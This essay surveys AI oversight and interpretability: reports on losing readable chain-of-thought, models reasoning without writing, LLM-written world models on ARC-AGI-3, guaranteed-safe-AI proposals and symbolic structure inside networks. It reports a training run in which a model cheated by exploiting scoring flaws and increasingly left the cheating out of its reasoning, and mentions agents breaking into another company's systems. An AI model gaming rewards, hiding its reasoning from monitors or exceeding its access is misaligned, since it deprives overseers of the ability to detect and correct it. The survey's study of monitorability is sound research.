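The attraction is again efficiency. In 2023 Jesse Mu, Xiang Lisa Li and Noah Goodman trained language models to compress an instruction into a few "gist tokens", whose internal vectors replaced the original text. The method compressed prompts by a factor of up to 26 and cut computation by up to 40 per cent, with little loss of quality. Something like this would clearly be useful to an agent with years of notes.

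An overseer would lose the ability to make small corrections if memories were stored as vectors instead of text. If the cleaners move from Tuesday to Wednesday, a building manager can change one word in a text file. With a vector, the manager could delete the whole memory, assuming someone could identify it, but could not easily change only the day.

### "Loss of Oversight"

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a survey of how such changes might affect the people who check AI systems. For the report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, governments, non-profit groups and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties that AI systems happen to have and may not keep.

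UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* names three properties that oversight relies on: models reason in text, they have a limited ability to game their evaluations, and their internal representations make sense to people. The researchers found more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. They judged text reasoning to be the most informative signal available today and under significant pressure. They also noted that developers do not routinely measure many of the properties they rely on, so some could disappear unnoticed.

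According to the report, today's systems store memories and communicate with one another in text, which helps overseers. Future systems might use vector memory or keep updating their weights between sessions, and either could undermine oversight. Methods for examining a network's internals are promising, but the researchers do not think they are mature enough to make up for the loss of readable text.

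The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace text reasoning. They also disagreed about how much networks use concepts that people lack, which affects whether anyone could translate the vectors used in latent reasoning. Finally, they disagreed about whether it would be enough to monitor a system's actions and block or undo suspicious ones. If so, losing the text would matter less. But actions are most informative when they are obviously harmful on their own, and a step in a long plan may not be.

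Jordan Taylor, giving a personal view, called current oversight "Not great, not terrible", because people can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave. The worry was that catching them would become harder, and within months the institute had measurements on the question.

### Doing more without writing

On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In one test, models had to solve maths problems without written working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about six minutes.

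*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that, before Astra's release, the institute made a lower estimate of about 30 minutes and warned that some of the test problems might have been in the model's training data. If they were, the true jump is smaller.

Models have also become better at following instructions about what their reasoning text should contain. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at this, and took it as good news. By December the institute had found clear improvement, although models still struggled to keep following the instructions over very long stretches of text. Its test used explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use. Together with the maths results, though, it means the visible reasoning of the newest models is a less complete record than that of models a year older.

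OpenAI researchers traced part of the change to *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, could do more reasoning without writing. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Some changes of architecture also let models do more without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning text. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

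The small arithmetic model suggests why. If better pretraining let it do four steps per pass instead of two, it would no longer need to write "17". The number would disappear from the text even though nobody had trained the model to hide its reasoning or given it a latent channel. Developers could decide against latent reasoning and still see less and less of a model's reasoning in its text, because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity.

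Sources disagree about how much of Astra's change comes from its architecture. Tomek Korbak, who was a researcher at OpenAI when the company released Astra, attributed the change to greater intelligence instead. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the jump is too large for that. It estimates that Astra's general ability would have produced a figure of five to nine minutes, and suggests that something else may also have changed. The answer matters because developers can drop a design feature much more easily than they can give up making models better at prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls for every leading laboratory to publish how the two quantities are related in its own models, which would help settle the question.

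### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Reasoning text helps developers find flaws in their own tests, see how training has changed a model, and investigate accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, outside investigators used the reasoning transcripts to find out how. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, said that working without the transcripts "would have greatly undermined" it, according to Gizmodo.

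OpenAI preserves the text mainly by not applying training pressure to it. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that if training rewards only the outcome, a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run that did put training pressure on the model's written thoughts. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and the share of these cases in which its reasoning did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

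A developer that chooses not to train a model's reasoning cannot correct bad reasoning directly, and Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that such correction could make models substantially safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers might have to turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. All else being equal, it recommends architectures that need text for long reasoning until people can read a model's internals as well as they can read the text.

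OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly because publishing it would create pressure to make it look respectable. A hospital that uses one of these models therefore has less to inspect than OpenAI does.

Even the rule against training the reasoning is getting harder to follow. Pachocki writes that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

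Some researchers prefer training models to write informative reasoning over leaving the reasoning text untrained. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning text carries more information, in the information-theoretic sense, about its output. The reward involves no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The added training improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, and also in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. It makes a model more likely to write its reasoning down, but it cannot make a model that no longer needs written reasoning depend on it again.

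## Programs and world models written by language models, 2023 to 2026

Language models can write programs as well as notes, and in both they can introduce terms that a designer didn't supply. If a program needs a variable for how slippery a floor is, the model can create and name one, then write rules that use it. Symbolic systems might then stop depending on their designers, while people could still read the programs.

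The first systems of this kind mostly wrote policies. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, saved working programs as skills it could reuse. But a policy written for one goal is often little use for another. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had a language model write the world model instead, so that a planner could use the same program to search for ways to reach different goals. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) also notes that the finished program runs on an ordinary computer, so people can inspect, replay and test it without the language model.

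### Observe, write, check, repair

WorldCoder works in a loop:

1. The agent takes a few random actions and records the situation before each one, the situation after it and any reward.
2. A language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) receives some of these records and writes a Python program to predict them.
3. The computer runs the program on every record.
4. If a prediction is wrong, the language model receives the failed case and repairs the program. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the program fits the whole record.
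5. A planner uses the program to find actions that lead to the goal. The agent carries them out, and a wrong prediction sends it back to step 4.

Suppose the delivery robot moves along a corridor of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7. Squares 3, 5 and 6 have slippery tiles and the rest have carpet. The robot's records include the type of floor, but nothing says that it matters. After two moves, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, the language model writes:

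```
def move_right(x, floor):
    return x + 1
```

On the third move the program predicts square 3, but the robot slides over the tile and stops on square 4. Given this failure, the language model changes the last line:

```
    return x + 2 if floor[x + 1] == "tile" else x + 1
```

The new program fits all three moves. The planner uses it to get from square 4 to square 7, and predicts two moves, with a stop on square 6. Instead, the robot slides across both tiles and reaches square 7 in one move. The language model then replaces the line with a loop that keeps the robot moving until it reaches carpet, and the revised program fits all four moves.

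The second version was easy to read and matched everything the robot had experienced, but it was still wrong. The designer's choice of what to record also mattered. If the records had left out the floor type, the program would have needed a special rule for square 2 to fit the third move, and that rule would fail in the next corridor.

Tang and colleagues also require WorldCoder's programs to be optimistic, meaning that each program must imply that the agent can reach its goal. An agent that has been told to open a door with a key but has never earned a reward might therefore write a program that rewards touching the key. That guess may be wrong, but testing it gets the agent to the key. In a simulated household with few rewards, WorldCoder achieved nothing without this requirement.

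### Fifty actions or a million steps

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Levels with five or more boxes remained too hard for WorldCoder, because its planner could not search far enough.

GPT-4's training data almost certainly covered Sokoban, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, but an agent that used GPT-4 to choose each move solved only about 15 per cent of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a version of the game with a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. Still, like HYDRA, WorldCoder started with a great deal of relevant knowledge, though from pretraining rather than from a designer.

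A single program becomes hard to write and repair as the world gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead used hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. The system turns each program's prediction into probabilities, raises them to the power of the program's weight, multiplies the results across programs and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, one program with a weight of 1 might give the player a 0.8 chance of falling and a 0.2 chance of staying put, while another with a weight of 2 gives 0.3 and 0.7. Falling gets 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 and staying gets 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098, so the combined chance of falling is 42 per cent. Training adjusts the weights to fit the record, and the system deletes programs whose weights become very small.

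PoE-World learned two Atari games from demonstrations of under 1,000 frames, plus at most 3,000 further steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a dangerous room before earning any points, it fetched the key and scored 100. The reinforcement learning method PPO had not scored after 20 million steps. PoE-World also fetched the key in a rearranged version with more enemies and ladders.

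In Pong, PoE-World lost by an average of 12 points. PPO, which trains a neural network, lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. Program-based models learned quickly in this game, but the network played much better with enough practice.

The complete PoE-World models are more than 4,000 lines long. A person can read any one of the small programs, but the system's predictions also depend on the programs' weights, much as ACT-R's behaviour depends on the utilities attached to its rules.

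*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applied the approach to board and card games. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given each game's rules in English and records of five matches, and it wrote a simulator of the game. A planner then chose moves by trying out 1,000 continuations in the simulator. In nine of ten games, including three of the four the researchers invented for the test, the planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

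The code writing failed mainly on gin rummy. After 500 calls to the language model, the simulator got more than a fifth of its test predictions wrong, probably because the game's scoring has many stages. The system still beat Gemini at gin rummy, but only because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited.

### What people still supply

Language models have taken over most of the rule writing in these systems. People still decide what the rules can be about:

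| System | What the language model wrote | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Rules for movement and reward | Named objects with positions and properties, such as whether a door is locked |
| PoE-World | Hundreds of small rules about objects | A demonstration, and an object detector patched by hand for each game |
| Code World Models | A complete game simulator | The rules in English, recorded games and a list of functions to fill in |

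Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested only two Atari games because fixing the detector for every Atari game would have taken too much work. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck had moved from the rules to perception, which critics in the 1980s had identified as the real difficulty. WorldCoder has the same limit, since it needs a deterministic world already represented in discrete symbols.

### Games without instructions

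ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests adaptation with much less help. It contains 135 turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player can see the grid and the available actions but is not told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both across several levels.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they tried. Every game was completed by at least two people, but some were hard, and 12 of the 14 people who tried one game failed to complete it.

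The score rewards learning from few actions. For each completed level it is

100 × (h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 115, where *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed the level and *a* is the number the AI system used. Later levels count for more. The second has twice the weight of the first, the third has three times the weight, and so on. A game's total also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

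Suppose a game has three levels and the median person needs 20 actions for each. A system that takes 10, 20 and 40 actions scores 115 (reduced from 400), 100 and 25. Its total is (115 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 25) / 6 = 65. If it never finished the third level, its average would be 52.5, but its total would be limited to 50 because the first two levels carry half the weight. Time spent thinking does not affect the score.

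In spring 2026 the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings from two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The models often identified an action's local effect correctly but failed to turn it into a general rule. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong theory. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, but the model never recovered from it on the second.

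A model that mistakes a new game for Breakout has a problem much like the blindness Winograd and Flores described. Its concepts come from training data instead of a designer, but they can still be wrong for the situation.

The scores then rose very quickly. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lists the best results in ARC Prize's standard test, which uses games that are not public. During the test, a model's only memory is the notes it keeps.

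| Model | By | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 1.52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% |

ARC Prize also runs a second test, in which the model keeps its internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on this test. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent in November, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent. Smaller systems are catching up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 per cent. The competition's winning programs are open source and run offline.

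Learned systems can now adapt to unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as most people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second test Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But the games are small, closed worlds in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

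### How much of Astra's play could people read?

In the standard test, Astra kept its working model of each game in its notes, using a shorthand it had made up. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms, and the plan lists in order the changes to their lengths. Other notes recorded where the player stood, which way it faced and which squares worked as buttons. A reader can decode most of this while watching a recording of the game, but would struggle with the notes alone. The Decoder had reported similar algebraic notes from Claude Opus 5 in July.

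ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for the patrols' movements, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Nobody had given it the concept of a patrol for that game, and an engineer could open the file and read how the program modelled the patrols' behaviour.

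The near-perfect score came from a different setup in the second official test, where Astra carried reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize could not see. Keeping this reasoning raised the best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, made the runs several times faster and roughly halved the tokens used on games solved both with and without it. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to prefer the version that outsiders can inspect less, even if their own staff can still read the reasoning.

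### Accurate models that lost

Tycho is a program that connects a language model to the games and lets it write a world model in Python. Lehmann and colleagues used it to test whether a more accurate world model leads to better play. In July 2026 they ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games in four ways:

| Who wrote the world model | Score | Predictions that matched | Levels completed (of 183) |
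|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | – | 157 |
| The playing agent, when it chose to | 85.36 | 13.9% | 162 |
| A second agent, when the player asked | 88.49 | 16.2% | 166 |
| A second agent, automatically after failed checks | 83.07 | 88.1% | 162 |

Automatic repair made the models far more accurate, but it brought no matching gain in score and didn't produce the best play. Each arrangement had only one run, so the exact order may be partly luck, though the gap in accuracy is much too large to be luck.

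One game shows how an accurate model can fail. The second agent wrote a simulator of a gripper and some blocks that repeatedly reproduced every move so far. A person who checked it would have found that it described the blocks correctly. But the player had not yet won a level, so the record did not show what winning required. The agents guessed the goal from pictures at the edge of the screen, found long plans that reached it in the simulator and carried them out. After 314 actions they had not completed a level.

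The record can also miss rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) argues that accuracy on randomly played games, the check Lehrach and colleagues used, does not show that a simulator is good enough to play with. If a rule matters in one move in 1,000, a record of 300 moves has a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of never showing it. A program without the rule would then pass every test, but a strong opponent could make the rule decide the game.

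In other games, a visible mismatch between prediction and outcome was very useful. In a maze, GPT-5.6 Sol's program predicted that the player could safely enter a patrol's square because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but the animation showed the patrol exploding. The second agent corrected the rule, and the new program matched all 168 moves it was tested on. The planner then found a 12-step route that finished the level. Retrodict, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, goes further by requiring a proposed rule to explain the recorded history before the agent uses any actions on it.

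Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison in November with newer models, this time with three runs of each arrangement. Every arrangement averaged at least 98.68, including the one with no world model. The cost of a perfect score fell from $2,986 in July to about $31. OpenAI's models still wrote world models when they could, and used 2 to 6 per cent fewer actions with them. Anthropic's models almost never used Tycho's tools for writing one unless the system required it, though they wrote some search code of their own. When the system did require it, they used 6 to 14 per cent fewer actions, at roughly three times the cost.

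A readable world model has become optional for these games. Someone who wants one for oversight may have to require it and provide the extra resources it needs.

Tycho's designers also told the agent that levels share rules, that people can solve them, and that marks at the screen's edge may be timers or lives. Opus 4.8 scored 4.79 on the public games in ARC Prize's standard setup and 88.49 in Tycho's best setup. This gap shows that a model's score can still depend heavily on what people build around it, but the two setups differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the hints alone.

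### Proofs that nobody has to understand

A readable program can be wrong, and tests on past cases may not reveal the error. A proof gives stronger assurance and does not have to be readable. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small part of Lean does the checking, and it works the same way whether a person, a search program or a neural network found the proof.

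A mathematician who can't follow a proof can still rely on the result if Lean has checked the proof and the statement it checked is the intended theorem. Someone has to read that statement and its definitions, but they are usually far shorter than the proof.

The corridor program's second version was the opposite case, because anyone could understand it but nothing guaranteed that it was right. An overseer benefits from having both a short statement that people can read and a long argument that a machine can check.

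### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to apply this combination to AI systems themselves. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

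The AI system can remain an unreadable network. People audit the world model and the specification, and a computer checks the proof. Above some level of risk or capability, Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to show that their systems are safe, just as critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards.

The obvious objection is that the world model may leave out something important. Suppose that in the delivery robot's world model, the robot stops within 0.3 metres of braking. The robot always brakes half a metre from a staircase, so the verifier proves that it never falls. Then someone mops the floor, the robot needs 0.7 metres to stop, and it falls down the stairs, even though every step of the proof was correct.

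Supporters reply that a world model can be conservative without being complete. It could allow for any stopping distance up to 0.8 metres. The verifier would then reject the old policy and accept one that brakes 0.8 metres from the stairs. This covers wet floors even if the model doesn't represent wetness. PoE-World similarly predicts a range of possible falls instead of the exact physics. The drawbacks are that the robot is slower and that the auditors have to know 0.8 metres is enough, since spilled oil might make it slide further.

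A second safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with events while the system runs. The November version of Tycho could stop a sequence of moves at the first unexpected frame, and a robot could stop and call for help when it slid further than predicted. This works well unless the first unexpected event does the damage, as when a robot slides at the top of a staircase and falls.

The objection is more serious in some settings than in others. Engineers have good mathematical models of power grids and can put sensible limits on what those models leave out. Nobody has a comparable model of how months of conversation with a chatbot affect someone's beliefs, and a proof based on a poor model would be worth little.

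Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems were about to do. It planned to try the gatekeeper first in fields such as energy, where much of the modelling already exists.

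## Symbolic structure found inside trained networks, 1988 to 2026

A language model can write readable programs, but it stores its own knowledge in a distributed representation. Vernon and colleagues included unreadability in their definition of an emergent system. Researchers have since found that some trained networks arrange their numbers much as a symbolic system arranges its symbols, though seeing this takes some algebra. The work grew out of a dispute in the late 1980s over whether networks could represent structure.

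### "John loves the girl"

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) called this property *systematicity*. A tourist learning from a phrase book lacks it, because they can memorise one sentence without learning to say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic because thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts. They also argued that networks lack such parts, which symbolic systems have by design.

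Fodor and Pylyshyn saw two problems with giving a network one unit for John as subject, another for "loves" and a third for the girl as object. First, the units for John as subject and John as object would have nothing in common, so a network could have one without the other. Second, the same units would be active for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units, such as one for the person who loves Mary, would distinguish these sentences, but the network would need about as many units as there are sentences.

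Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a symbolic system, as other computers do. In that case, they said, the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for network-based theories of thought, which either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by bringing symbols back. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument wrongly assumes that networks have no structured representations, because several researchers had already tried to build such representations into them.

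An overseer has less reason to care whether a network counts as mere hardware. If the network contains symbols, the overseer needs to know whether anyone can find and read them.

### Multiplying a word by its role

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with a way to store structure in a distributed representation. Suppose a network represents "cats" by the list of numbers (1, 0) and "dogs" by (0, 1). If it represents a sentence by adding up its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come out as (1, 1). (The verb is the same in both, so this example leaves it out.)

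Smolensky fixes this by giving each role its own vector too, such as (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. The *tensor product*, written ⊗, *binds* a word to its role by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranging the results in a grid. The sum of these grids represents the whole sentence. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each grid.

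| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Words added without roles | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Subject ⊗ its role | [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 1 0] |
| Object ⊗ its role | [0 0; 0 1] | [0 1; 0 0] |
| Sum of the two grids | [1 0; 0 1] | [0 1; 1 0] |

The two sentences now differ. The subject of the first can be found by multiplying each row of its grid by the subject's vector and adding up the results, which gives (1, 0), the vector for "cats". That vector is the same whichever role "cats" fills, so the two sentences share their parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

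These vectors are unusually tidy. Suppose instead that "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). "Cats chase dogs" then becomes [3 1; 4 −2], and none of the four numbers stands for cats or for the subject. But multiplying each row by the subject's vector gives 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (2, 1), or "cats". The same steps with the object's vector give (1, 3), or "dogs". Anyone with the role vectors can therefore recover both words exactly, though the representation would probably look unreadable to someone who saw only the four numbers.

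Smolensky wanted to combine symbolic structure with the flexibility of networks. He thought networks that merely ran symbolic programs would be "just as brittle" as the programs. He also expected that if networks ever learned to represent language by themselves, people would need an analysis like his to explain how.

### An equation in place of an encoder

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, (2026) looked for symbolic structure in networks not designed to have it.

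They began with small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of such a network, the encoder, turns the list into a vector. The other half, the decoder, uses the vector to write the reversed list. The researchers fitted this equation to the encoder's vectors:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each *f* is a vector for a letter and each *r* is a vector for its position. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the resulting grid into a vector of the right size. The researchers choose what counts as a position, and training finds the numbers that bring the equation's output as close as possible to the encoder's. They then remove the encoder, give the equation's output to the original decoder, and count how often the decoder still writes the correct list.

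The decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in each of ten networks when positions were counted from both ends of the list. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, as one might expect when the task is to reverse a list. An equation that ignored order also failed. But ignoring order worked well when the networks had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

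So whether the equation fits a network depends on the roles chosen, and not just on how many adjustable numbers it has. A scheme that described each position by its neighbouring letters had 729 roles but did worse than one that counted from both ends, which had only 21.

### Seven language models and four domains

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models with public weights, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They examined the vector each model computes for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence, because that vector can draw on all the preceding text. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from this vector, then gave that network the vector computed from the equation instead.

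For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect with either set of vectors. For complicated sentences, the equation's vectors worked better than the model's own. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the separate network reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences from the model's vectors and 96 per cent from the equation's. McCoy and colleagues think the model's vectors follow the symbolic pattern imperfectly, while the equation's follow it exactly. They take this as support for Smolensky's view that networks approach symbolic systems without quite becoming them.

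This test showed what a new network could extract from the vectors, but the language model itself might not use the same structure. The researchers therefore gave GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language, such as working out 7 + −6 × 3, predicting the output of a short Python program, and making a sentence passive. They replaced its vectors for every word of the problem, at all 25 layers, with vectors from fitted equations. Only the wording common to every problem kept its original vectors.

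GPT-OSS remained almost as accurate as before, with the largest drop, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Its original accuracy was 76 per cent on the logic task, 94 per cent on making sentences passive and above 96 per cent on the other tasks.

The equations that worked best treated each word's vector as a record of that word and all the words before it, with a role for each pair of positions. Arithmetic needed 185 roles and the code task needed 3,771. Each task needed a separate equation for each layer. A person can understand the form of these equations, but the full set contains too many numbers to read.

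### Moving "clever"

If the whole vector is a sum of parts, a person should be able to change one part and leave the rest alone. Take the sentence "The spy helped the clever poet". To move the adjective, McCoy and colleagues' method calculates

new vector = old vector − (*clever* as the object's adjective) + (*clever* as the subject's adjective).

GPT-OSS should then respond as if its input had been "The clever spy helped the poet". When asked for the present tense, for example, it should write "The clever spy helps the poet". Edits that moved an adjective in this way succeeded 98 per cent of the time in the present-tense task. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of that type succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent.

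The "clever" edit also has to change the vectors of later words, because they carry information about "clever" too. When the researchers edited only the target word's vector, they could still usually replace one word with another, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. Correcting a model's reading of a sentence by editing a single vector could therefore leave the old structure in place in other vectors.

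McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the equation captured real combinations of words and roles or just stored a separate vector for each pair. They left certain pairs out of the fitting, such as the letter C in third place, and tested the equation on lists that contained them. With three missing pairs, a method that placed the other letters correctly and guessed the rest would be right one time in six. The equations did clearly better than guessing for nearly every network, though GPT-OSS's arithmetic was one of the exceptions.

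As a control, the researchers built a network that assigned an unrelated random vector to each pair of letter and position, much like the separate units that Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised. The equation fitted this network well on familiar pairs but failed completely on new ones. A good fit on familiar pairs is therefore weak evidence of symbolic structure, and a good fit on new pairs is much stronger evidence.

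Even a network with this structure may handle new combinations badly. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that training may organise the vectors only for combinations that appear in the training data. By contrast, a symbolic system's rule about objects applies to any noun.

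### From a small network to Python

McCoy and colleagues' equations describe what a network's vectors contain, but not how the network computes them or uses them. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, translated the computation itself into code. Their method, MIPS, works on small *recurrent* networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a vector called the hidden state after each item. It has four steps:

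1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest that gets every test answer right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its answers.
3. Look for whole numbers or binary digits in the hidden states.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce each update, and put them into a Python program.

Suppose that in the third step the hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can recover the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, which the network had stored multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added.

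One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of an output digit and a carried digit. MIPS produced a program built around two lines:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here *c* and *d* are the digits to add, *b* is the digit carried from the previous column and *a* is the output. The symbol ^ makes the output 1 if an odd number of the three digits are 1. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts on the right with 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The next column has 1, 0 and the carried 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The last column has only the carried 1, so the answer is 100, or 4. This is the usual method of adding with a carry, which the network learned from examples. Michaud and colleagues then used a proof-checking program to show that the code adds any binary numbers correctly,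 including numbers outside the test set.

The researchers tested MIPS only on tasks that the networks had learned perfectly. It solved 32 of the 62, counting only programs that were right every time. Some failures came from noise in the hidden states, which put a few wrong entries in the tables MIPS used to find formulas. On other tasks, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network had used continuous quantities that MIPS could not turn into whole numbers.

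GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks by writing programs from examples, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Current models are much stronger, so that comparison is out of date. However, a language model that sees only examples may still write a correct program that works quite differently from the network, while MIPS starts from the network's own states.

Translating a network into Python doesn't guarantee that people will understand the result. For a network that added the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without the simplifying step produced a correct program with starting values such as 198 and 483 and lines such as `next_d = -b+e-x+472`. With that step, it produced a correct program that was easy to understand because it stored the last five numbers and added them up.

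### Attention heads as programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) applied a looser kind of translation to language models. Transformers contain *attention heads*, which determine how much each word draws on other words (in most language models, earlier ones). For each text, a head produces a table of weights in which each row adds up to 1.

The researchers recorded these tables while models processed simple children's stories. They gave a summary of each head's behaviour to another language model, which wrote a Python program to predict the table from the text alone. An automated process scored each program by its overlap with the real table, then prompted the language model to revise it once, using examples of where the program had done well and badly. The researchers produced 1,664 programs for the four models they studied, at a cost of about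 $150.

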